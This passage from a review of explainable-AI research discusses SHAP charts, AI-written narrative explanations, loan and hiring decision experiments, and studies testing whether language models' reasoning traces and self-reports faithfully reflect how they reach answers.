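Rago and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed findings. In one, on automated financial advice, text explanations raised trust more than graphical ones. In another, lay users preferred visual explanations but misinterpreted them more easily than text. The ratings in the cancer study do not show whether display would change a medical decision. In an earlier experiment with the same algorithm, a chart of feature weights gave general practitioners no more benefit than the prediction alone.

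### Showing that the weights add up

An ordinary bar chart doesn't show that the weights in an additive explanation add up, but the SHAP software's waterfall and force plots do. For the refused applicant, a waterfall plot would start at the baseline of 20, rise to 65 for her credit score (+45), rise to 90 for her debts (+25), and fall to 80 for her income (−10). A force plot puts the weights on one line, with those that raise the output on one side of the 80 and those that lower it on the other.

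Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, tested whether these charts help. In their first experiment, 267 people with at least a bachelor's degree saw explanations of two predicted house prices, each in a different one of the three formats. They answered nine questions about each house: two on which features mattered most, four on whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and three on the combined effect of several features.

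People answered questions about equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even questions about combined effects. They did worse with force plots, particularly if they saw a force plot first. The odds of correctly answering a question about the most important features were about half as high with a force plot as with a bar chart. People also found force plots less informative.

The waterfall plot did slightly better than the bar chart only among people on their second house, on the questions about direction and combined effects. Perhaps people need some practice before seeing the total build up helps them. But anyone who can read two labelled bars can add them, so it isn't surprising that the extra lines made little difference.

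The standard waterfall plot runs from bottom to top, and the standard force plot puts positive weights on the left, which seemed likely to confuse people. Collaris and colleagues reversed both and repeated the experiment with 279 new people, but the redesigned charts were no better than bar charts. The force plot no longer looked much worse, although the evidence that it had improved was weak. The researchers' tentative recommendation of bar charts seems right for helping people understand the weights, but the experiments did not measure trust or reliance.

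In one question about combined effects, people had to find the minimal set of features that would put the house price above a certain value, which is close to finding a sufficient subset. Few got it right, and only 52% would have done so even if sets with unnecessary features had counted. People evidently find it hard to work out a sufficient subset from a list of weights.

Readers who add the weights correctly can still choose a subset that isn't sufficient for the model's prediction. At the invented bank, the baseline of 20 plus the weight of 25 for debts reaches the 45 points needed for a refusal, so high debts seem sufficient. But an otherwise average applicant with high debts has only 40 points and gets the loan. A chart that makes addition easier might encourage this mistake.

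A display can also reverse the signs of the weights without changing their sizes. The refused applicant's income has a weight of −10 towards refusal, which the bank could show as +10 towards approval. Rago and colleagues describe an experiment in which framing weights positively made them significantly easier to understand. None of the three standard SHAP charts reframes weights this way.

### Turning weights into a story

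A language model can also turn the weights into prose. The applicant might read that her low credit score was the main reason for the refusal, that her high debts also counted against her, and that her good income helped but not enough. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes such a narrative as a plausible summary of why and how the most important features contribute. SHAP weights don't contain the "why", so if the narrative adds that people with high debts have less money left for repayments, that comes from the language model's general knowledge, not the bank's model. Such additions may be why narratives appeal to people, since Pacer and Lombrozo found that people like explanations that leave fewer causes unexplained.

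A second language model can check a narrative by extracting its claims and comparing them with the SHAP table. This can catch a wrong sign or ranking, but because the table is the reference, the check can't reveal weights that misrepresent the model being explained.

Marusich and colleagues describe experiments by Martens and colleagues (2025), in which general users found a narrative more convincing than the SHAP explanation alone in 93% of cases. The narratives also tended to greatly improve people's understanding of the model's reasoning, as measured by a test. This is one of the better results for narratives, because people's understanding improved without any change in whether they agreed with the model's decisions.

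In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested narratives with a wider range of displays. They gave images of SHAP, LIME and other charts to a language model, which wrote an explanation of each. The 128 participants judged charts with and without this text in seven scenarios. On five-point scales, the text raised their self-rated understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. Both gains were highly significant, and people with the least experience of such charts gained most.

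In a mediation analysis, the increase in perceived understanding accounted for part of the increase in trust. But the researchers did not test whether participants actually understood the model better, and they acknowledge that their design couldn't manipulate perceived understanding separately from the text. People may just find a chart less intimidating with a paragraph next to it. The experiment is good evidence that narratives make people feel better informed, but it doesn't show whether the additional trust was deserved.

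*Quality Without Usefulness* tests whether narratives of SHAP values help with decisions, but its readers were two language models standing in for people. The language models judged forecasts of a household's electricity use. In one task, they estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2% when they also had a narrative. Narratives did not improve accuracy in any of the five experiments. In one experiment with placebo text as a control, having text to read raised the language models' confidence regardless of its content.

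The most worrying result was that the narratives appeared to make readers less likely to flag forecasts based on abnormal inputs as unreliable. A fluent writer can justify almost any set of weights, including ones that should raise suspicion. But the readers were language models, which may not react to text as people do, so the result is mainly a reason to repeat the experiment with people.

### Four kinds of explanation for loan advice

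Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, compared several kinds of explanation in a task much like that of the bank's officers. They assigned 288 people to six groups. One group decided on loan applications without help. Another saw a model's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation, and its overall accuracy of 83%. The other four groups saw all this plus one kind of explanation:

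- SHAP weights in a bar chart
- an anchor in a table, with its precision and coverage
- the three most similar past applications
- three counterfactuals, each a changed version of the application that would reverse the recommendation.

Each participant practised on eight loan applications with feedback and then decided on eight more without it. Participants had little experience with loans and earned a small bonus for each correct decision. Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy between any two groups, although they had expected feature weights to produce the most accurate decisions.

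The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. When it was high, participants were more likely to follow the recommendation and found the decision easier. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model on each of the eight applications.

| Recommendation | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90.4%, 85.4% | 71.2%, 56.2%, 44.2% |
| Wrong | 85.4%, 72.9% | 72.1% |

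On average, participants agreed with the model's wrong recommendations about 77% of the time and with its right ones about 69% of the time. The model probably went wrong on applications that also looked misleading to people, so this difference doesn't mean that they preferred bad advice. But it does show that they could do little to correct the model. Averaged over the eight applications, their decisions were right about 52% of the time, while the model was right on five of the eight, or 62.5%. The researchers had deliberately included more wrong recommendations than an accuracy of 83% would suggest, so participants had good reason to trust the model more than it deserved.

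Counterfactuals came closest to helping, but their effect on overall accuracy missed the researchers' significance threshold of .01 (p = .0149). A post hoc analysis found that the effect depended on whether the model was right. The coefficients suggest that nearly all of the benefit came from applications where the model was wrong, when appropriate reliance means rejecting its recommendation. However, this result came from one group of about 48 people, each of whom saw only three wrong recommendations. People also rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature weights, so a bank that chose explanations by their ratings would have rejected the most promising kind.

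Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, and twelve complained that they were hard to understand or gave no reasoning. One of the critics said that some rules contained more information than others, which made the choices harder. Anchors vary in length and tend to be longest when the prediction is a close call, so people may get the longest rules when they most need help.

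The other formats divided people too. Eight found the feature weights helpful, while ten wanted to know how the model had arrived at them. Similar cases had eleven supporters and eleven critics, and counterfactuals had six of each. Each group had about 48 people, most of whom fell on neither side, so these counts can't show which format people preferred. They do suggest that rules and weights leave different questions open, since critics of the rules wanted a reason for the conditions, while critics of the weights wanted one for the numbers.

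### Changing people's minds

Cau and Spano recorded only a final decision on each application. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked for an answer before and after the AI's advice. Their 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, helped by an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Some participants saw no explanation, and the others saw feature weights as coloured highlights in the student's data, a bar chart, or text.

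People switched to the AI's answer 42.9% of the time when it disagreed with their first answer. Compared with no explanation, the odds of switching were about 5 times as high with bars and 6.5 times as high with text, while highlights made no significant difference. These estimates are very uncertain, with a plausible range for text of 2 to almost 22 times.

Some of this difference may come from a change of AI, although the result looks like the strongest evidence in this section that display alone affects reliance. The groups with highlights or no explanation came from an earlier round of the study, where the researchers chose the AI's answers in advance and worked backwards to the weights. The groups with bars and text had a real model and SHAP values, so the content was not quite the same. Bars and text were in the same round, but their results were too close to tell which was more persuasive.

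The next table separates good advice from bad. It shows how often people switched to the AI's answer in some of the groups.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Bars, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

Inexperienced people shown text switched to the AI's advice almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Experienced people were better at telling right advice from wrong with text, but not with bars. Spillner and colleagues report these subgroup figures without testing them, so the difference between text and bars could easily be chance. Still, no format led people to switch often to good advice but rarely to bad advice.

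Many participants did not read the explanations closely. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of the people who were shown it did not follow it. This was an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and people generally spent only about half as long on the advice when it agreed with them. They may well read more carefully when they disagree. Still, people often skip explanations, which limits what designers can gain by perfecting the wording of each one.

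Overall, participants improved from 65.5% correct before the advice to 72.3% after it. The AI alone would have scored 73%.

### Good advice and bad advice

Marusich and colleagues cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues as evidence that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions beyond what the AI's prediction achieves alone. Truss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found that explanations improved performance. Both findings can be true if the comparisons differ. People who get a prediction and an explanation may well do better than people who get no help, even if the prediction accounts for all of the improvement. A fair test of explanations therefore needs a group that sees only the prediction.

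It may be better not to show people the AI's advice at all. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This procedure was more accurate than explained AI advice in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. Those three came from a study of fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time and so made poor tiebreakers. However, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), which is about parole decisions, warns that judging joint human-AI decisions by accuracy alone can encourage unfair ones.

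Many researchers suspect that explanations mainly make people accept advice, whether or not it is right. *Quality Without Usefulness* summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations and did not improve joint performance. Van der Waa and colleagues found a similar result in their insulin experiment. Marusich and colleagues' result also supports this suspicion, and their participants seemed best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw no explanation.

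The claim is too strong as a general rule. In Cau and Spano's loan task, people with feature weights or rules were not significantly more accurate than others, but there is no sign that either format made them much more compliant. Martens and colleagues' narratives improved understanding without changing agreement. Some studies have also found that explanations helped people rely on AI more appropriately, or at least perform better.

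The clearest condition for explanations to help is that people know something about the task. Cau and Spano describe a 2022 study by Wang and Yin on predicting reoffending, in which feature weights helped people with some relevant knowledge understand the model, recognise its uncertainty and adjust their trust. Truss and colleagues say explanations may bring none of these benefits on unfamiliar tasks. They also describe experiments in which highlighted images improved the performance of professionals who inspected products for defects or read medical scans.

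These professionals could probably also check the advice. An inspector who sees a highlighted patch can look for a scratch there and dismiss the warning if there isn't one. A loan officer who sees a weight of 45 for a low credit score can confirm that the score is low, but not that the applicant will fail to repay. A rule has the same limitation, because the officer can easily check its conditions but not its conclusion. This could explain why explanations of loan advice have improved accuracy so little, though the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

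The kind of explanation may matter most when the model is confident and wrong. In a stock-trading experiment that Cau and colleagues published in 2023, people followed the model's confident but wrong advice more often when it was explained with similar past cases than with feature weights or rules. A few similar cases with the same label can look like independent confirmation, although the same model labelled them all.

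Designers can also change when the advice appears. Spillner and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think before accepting an answer, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people liked them less. They may also lead people to reject good advice. In Spillner and colleagues' own study, the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to switch, and people who started with the wrong answer kept it about half the time even when the AI was right.

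## Judging the written reasoning of language models

The invented bank could also give its application forms to a language model and ask for a decision with reasons. For the first refused applicant, the model might write that her credit score is low, her debts are high and her good income doesn't make up for them. This reads like a list of weights in prose, but nobody has calculated any weights and no numbers have to add up. If the model gives only her low score and high debts as reasons, this reads like a sufficient subset, but nobody has checked that it would refuse other applicants with the same two features.

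A language model can write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, that works towards an answer step by step, or a post-hoc explanation that justifies the answer afterwards. The trace can affect the answer, because the model uses it as input, but it can still leave out what determined the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that models generate self-explanations by the same process as their predictions, without access to information about that process, so the explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

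A full trace resembles a list of weights because it mentions many considerations, including some that count against the answer. Unlike a list of weights, though, it may include false starts that had no effect on the answer without marking them as unimportant. A short justification or a cited passage resembles a sufficient subset because it implies that nothing else was necessary. But a short justification may rely on general knowledge that isn't in the input, in which case there is no feature to keep or remove.

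### Length and confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length of an explanation affects people's confidence in a model's answer. In their second experiment, 179 people estimated the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) and some with a short one (24 to 34 words). Others came with no reasons, only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

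People were more confident with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident with the phrase alone. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, people who saw long explanations would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time, compared with 57% for people who saw only the phrase. Guessing would give 50%. In an earlier experiment with ordinary explanations, people scored about 59% to 60% on this measure, while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations didn't convey.

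These participants had little chance of checking the reasons. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right less often than the model would have been. Someone who knows the subject might benefit more from a longer explanation.

People also had much less confidence in answers that said "I am not sure" than in those that said "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues estimate that people would be better at judging answers if these phrases matched the model's internal probability. They based this estimate on responses where the two happened to match, so it is not yet known how well a system designed to match them would work.

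### One line of reasoning or three

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) compared shorter and longer reasoning from a more recent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 752 participants played hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged each of 40 candidates before and after seeing the AI's recommendation. For the first 20 candidates, the participants and the AI had ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than education or experience. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

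One group saw no reasoning, another saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third saw that line followed by two others that led to the same recommendation. The second and third conditions are similar to showing one sufficient subset or several.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
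| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

When participants knew more than the AI, brief and extensive reasoning both made them agree with it about four percentage points more often, with a negligible difference between the two. The researchers conclude that the reasoning led people to use less of their own knowledge. The agreement figures support this more convincingly than the last row does. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks, because reasoning had slightly improved accuracy on the first 20 candidates, which left less room for a gain.

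This result seems to conflict with the length effect that Steyvers and colleagues found, but Chen and colleagues measured agreement instead of confidence, and their participants had already made a decision of their own. Even the extensive version was a tidied form of Gemini's raw reasoning, so the experiment compared one reason with three, not a summary with a full trace.

Explanations can also make people more confident when they predict a model's behaviour. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without an explanation and then with one. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Explanations helped when they included a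 criterion that also applied to the new question, but they sometimes misled people. One participant read that mail carriers had a less dangerous job than some others and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

The explanations in this study included both reasoning traces and post-hoc justifications. Hong and Roth compared the two using language models as predictors and found no clear advantage for either. However, these models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so people might still find one kind more useful.

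### Rearranging the steps

Designers can also change a trace's layout without changing its content. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 undergraduates solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four layouts: ordinary text, interactive text, lines of simple code, or a graph with arrows between the quantities. Each student judged ten solutions and had to identify the step containing the error in any they thought wrong.

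| Layout | Correct verdicts | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive layouts did significantly better than ordinary text on both accuracy measures. They did not differ significantly from one another in correct verdicts, and none was significantly faster than ordinary text.

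Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The first column therefore can't show whether the new layouts made students more discerning or only more suspicious. The second column is better evidence, because students can't find the wrong step just by being suspicious. The paper also reports exactly the same overall test result for verdicts, error location and time, which is a mistake. The separate comparisons between layouts do differ, and the gap between 66% and 85% is large, so the graph probably did help.

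We can't tell which part of the design helped, because the interactive versions also added colours and a summary of the problem. The experiment also tested whether students could find mistakes planted in a calculation. Students can find such mistakes even if the trace doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

Other results on layout are less encouraging. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) reviews several recent studies. In one, highlighting parts of the reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones more persuasive. In another, people liked the experience more but performed no better.

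### What persuades and what predicts a right answer

If people can't check every step of an explanation, they have to judge it by other signs. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied which signs people respond to and which are informative. They organised trivia tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams, with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On each bonus question, a team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The teams made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an agent's answer.

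The researchers measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether the agent was right and whether the team adopted its answer.

| Predicts that the agent is right | Predicts that people adopt the answer |
|---|---|
| Understanding of the question (76%) | Presence of quotations (70%) |
| Coherence of the reasoning (72%) | Similarity in meaning (66%) |
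| | Overlap in wording (63%) |

Only one feature, how well the explanation was grounded in evidence from the question, was among the six best predictors of both. In one round, one agent agreed with the players' own guess with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players switched to the second agent's answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the text of the question.

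The left column may overstate what a careful reader could learn from the text. A language model scored the explanations for understanding and coherence, and it may have given some lower scores because it detected that the answer was wrong. The agents were also right about 59% of the time, so always predicting "right" would have done nearly as well.

The right column doesn't show that quotations caused people to adopt answers, because quotations may have been more common in answers that teams would have adopted anyway. From recordings of the games, the researchers found that teams relied on agreement between the agents in 54.8% of decisions, on their own knowledge in 35.0%, and on explanations in only 4.4%.

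Gor and colleagues recommend tying explanations to specific evidence, because explanations that did so were associated with 12% more appropriate switching. This is sensible if readers can check the evidence, as they could here. But a model can quote accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion. In an older experiment on checking claims, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people were more confident with retrieved passages than with a model's explanations, whether they judged correctly or not.

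The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, slightly above the 77.6% they would have reached by always picking the better of the two agents' answers. They rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. The team members were experts who gave their own answer first and could watch the agents succeed or fail over many rounds, so the result may not apply to someone reading a single explanation from an unfamiliar model.

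### Testing the evidence a model cites

When a model cites particular words as its evidence, researchers can test the citation by removing text. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, describes two standard scores. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives its original answer on the whole input x, and r for the cited words:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r).

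Suppose a language model refuses an application with a probability of 0.90. The probability is 0.85 with only the cited words and 0.30 without them, so the sufficiency score is 0.05 and the comprehensiveness score is 0.60. Both are good results, because the sufficiency score should be low and the comprehensiveness score high.

Evidence can be sufficient and still score poorly on comprehensiveness. If a review contains two phrases that are each enough for a positive verdict, removing one hardly changes the probability. A model that cites only that phrase has given a sufficient subset, but its low comprehensiveness score would make the phrase look unimportant.

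Like other deletion methods, these tests can produce unnatural inputs. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, as *From Plausible to Actionable* points out, so a changed answer after a single deletion may be due to chance. Repeating each test many times would solve this second problem, but the inputs could still be unnatural.

With those reservations, asking a model which evidence it used doesn't seem to be the best way to find out. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Fayyaz and colleagues in which feature attributions were more faithful than the explanations models wrote when prompted. Instead of relying on a model's unaided account, Bassan and colleagues trained neural networks to output a short sufficient subset with each prediction. Their method found concise, faithful subsets much more efficiently than searching for them afterwards,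 with similar predictive accuracy.

### Asking for the smallest change

Researchers have also asked language models for the smallest edit to the input that would change their own answer. Such an edit is a counterfactual, not a sufficient subset. If it works, it must change part of every subset that is sufficient in the strict sense, but it doesn't show what any of these subsets contains.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with between one billion and just over 70 billion parameters. The tasks were to classify film reviews and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The procedure had three steps:

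1. The model classifies a text.
2. It edits the text as little as possible so that its own classification should change.
3. It classifies the edited text, and the edit counts as faithful if the answer is different.

The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as relevant.

In one version, the model had to name the key evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and matched people's choices better, but they changed the model's answer less often. Readers would probably have preferred these explanations, even though they reflected the model's behaviour less accurately.

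An edit to an input can change a model's answer without being the smallest edit that would do so. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) used tables with a limited number of possible inputs, so the researchers could find the smallest change exactly. It found that the counterfactuals models gave for their own answers were unreliable. In a house-price task, reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B showed that the model could work with the distance between two inputs but didn't try to predict its own answer to the edited input.

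### Asking for weights

To check whether a model can report its own feature weights, researchers need to know what those weights are. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to use weights they already knew. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, without showing the models the weights.

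After training, the researchers used a new set of choices to estimate how heavily each model weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report their own weights. The table shows the correlation between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
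| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the models couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense. They couldn't have inferred them from their own choices either, because they made the choices and reported the weights in separate conversations. Training on accurate reports also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. The best correlation in studies of people describing their own choices is about 0.80.

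*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but points out that training may have taught the models a fact about themselves, which they then recalled without observing how they made any decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. The distinction matters little to someone who only wants to predict the model's usual choices, but recalled facts would not help anyone understand a decision that the model made in an unusual way.

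The reports describe how a model weighs attributes in general, not what each one contributed to a particular choice, so they are also not additive explanations as they stand. With a simple weighted sum like this one, a user could calculate the contributions by multiplying each weight by the difference between the two options on that attribute, but no such simple rule is available for most real decisions.

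A model can also make the right choices and misreport its reasons. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) trained models of several sizes on randomly generated preferences. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters made good decisions, but their reports had clearly negative faithfulness scores. Signs of faithful reporting about these preferences appeared only at 32 billion parameters, where one model eventually reached a faithfulness score of 0.83 without any training in self-report.

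### Predicting a model from its own words

The other way to check an explanation is to test whether it helps someone predict the model's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used this test to compare feature attributions directly with written reasoning. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. For the attributions, a method related to SHAP ranked the words or sentences of the passage, and a fixed template put the highest-ranked one into a statement. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

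| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning trace | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

The traces did best, but a single sentence chosen by an attribution method did far better than the model's own short justification. Showing the top three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attributions, the gain fell to about two points, even though the new prose was more fluent.

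Much of the traces' advantage had little to do with which model produced them. Llama's traces improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. A trace contains information about the passage, which helps predict any reader's answers to questions about it. In one of the successful examples, the trace includes a statement that the passage doesn't mention what the second question asks about.

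Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested much stronger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 18 models answered questions about people described by a few features, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted the answers for similar cases, most of which differed in one or two features. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

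(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, they provide a third of the possible 30-point gain. Explanations helped for every model, providing between 11% and 37% of the possible gain. Size made a clear difference among the Qwen 3 models but not among the proprietary ones.

To test whether the explanations reflected self-knowledge, the researchers replaced each one with an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and by 1.7 to 3 points for the other families. Self-explanations therefore contain some information that another model's explanations lack, but another model's explanations provide around nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the benefit seems to come from a plausible account of why any model might give that answer.

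The predictors were also language models, and people may use the same explanations less well, as readers of GPT-4's explanations did. For GPT-5.2, 7.7% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, compared with 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 15% for the smallest Qwen model.

In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

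## What a fair comparison requires

Some experiments have found that people do better with rules than with weights, others have found the opposite, and others have found that people do about equally well with both. In most of these experiments, the explanations also differed in their display, their length or how well they suited the questions, and any of these differences could have produced the result. For example, in each of the two conflicting comprehension studies, one format answered the questions more directly. A fair comparison has to remove such differences or measure their effects.

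### Making the explanations comparable

Researchers often show each explanation the way its own software draws it. In the loan surveys in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, the anchors were mostly text, grouped values into ranges, and used colour to show the model's decision, while LIME showed its weights as bars. If people do better with LIME in such a test, they may just find bars easier to read than sentences. Researchers can check this by showing both weights and subsets as charts to some people and as text to others. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) compared counterfactuals shown as a table, counterfactuals shown as a graph, and no explanation.

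An easier solution is to use one layout for every explanation, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) did in comparing several versions of Shapley values. That works when every explanation is a list of numbers. But a layout that suits weights may not suit subsets, and an experiment with only one layout can't detect this.

Length causes a similar problem. If one group sees eight weights and another sees a subset of two features, a difference in ratings may only show that people like longer explanations, as they did in the conjoint experiments on loans. Researchers can match the lengths by showing only the two largest weights and adding up the rest under "other features". However, this removes one of the advantages of subsets, their brevity. It is better to vary the number of weights and test whether the ratings change.

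Both explanations must also be correct. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested the effect of errors by shifting the highlighted region so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part of the curve that determined the classification. People then predicted 69.0%, 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% of the classifications correctly, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing. A study that compared a fully correct explanation of one kind with a 70% correct explanation of the other could therefore find a gap of about 15 points even if format made no difference.

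For most real models, nobody knows the correct explanation, so the safest choice is a model with known rules. A model with eight yes-or-no features has only 256 possible inputs, so a computer can work out every Shapley value and every strict minimal subset exactly. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) applied the same idea to images, using an artificial dataset and a model with known biases. But people may use exact explanations of a small model differently from approximate explanations of a large one. A second experiment on a realistic model could test for this, but its results would be hard to interpret without those from the small model.

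Researchers also have to decide in advance which subset to show. The first refused applicant at the invented bank had two strict minimal subsets, one pairing her low credit score with her high debts and the other pairing it with her good income. Most people would find the subset with debts more sensible, but researchers who chose it for that reason would make subsets look better than they are. An algorithm might return the one with income because of the order in which it tested the features. A simple rule is to show the smallest subset and break ties at random. Showing all the minimal subsets would be more informative but would make the explanation longer.

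### Questions that don't give the answer away

A test question favours one format when that format states the answer, as weights do for which feature counted most and subsets do for which features are enough for the prediction. Researchers can ask both questions and report the scores separately, but a single total would depend on how many questions of each kind they included. For the main comparison, it is better to have people predict the model's output for new cases, because neither format states the answer.

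This only works if the explanations of the test cases stay hidden. In an extreme example from Im and colleagues, an explanation always highlights the upper half of a picture when the model detects a bird and the lower half when it doesn't. Anyone who noticed this could predict every output without learning what the model looks for. Ordinary explanations can reveal the answer too, since an anchor normally comes with its prediction and LIME's display often includes a predicted probability.

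Hiding the explanations during the test can change the result. In one of Im and colleagues' tasks, people judged which of two image classifiers was more likely to be right about a picture. They were correct 67.8% of the time without explanations. With one highlighting method, they were correct 80.0% of the time if they saw the highlights only during training, but 48.9% if they also saw them during the test. The groups were very small, so these figures are imprecise. Researchers should still decide beforehand which situation they want to study. A loan officer normally has the explanation in front of her, while an auditor may have to predict how the model will treat cases it hasn't seen yet.

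The test cases should include as many wrong model outputs as right ones, so that knowing the true answer doesn't help. This matters less for loans than for film reviews, since few people can tell whether a stranger will repay.

How researchers treat abstentions can reverse the ranking of LIME and anchors, so they should decide this before collecting data. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) shows how to do this by defining the test as a decision problem. For the bank, the unknown state is the model's decision, the possible actions are to predict a refusal, predict an approval or abstain, and the signal is the application with or without an explanation. The researchers must then choose a utility, the payoff for each action in each state.

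Suppose a correct prediction earns one point, a wrong one loses L points and an abstention earns nothing. Someone who is right with probability p can expect p − L(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than zero only if

p > L / (1 + L).

With a penalty of one point, people should answer whenever they are more than 50% sure, so on a yes-or-no question they have no reason to abstain. A penalty of three points raises that threshold to 75%. If researchers tell people the penalty and pay them by their score, the task sets how cautious people should be, and researchers don't have to interpret that caution afterwards.

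### Groups for comparison

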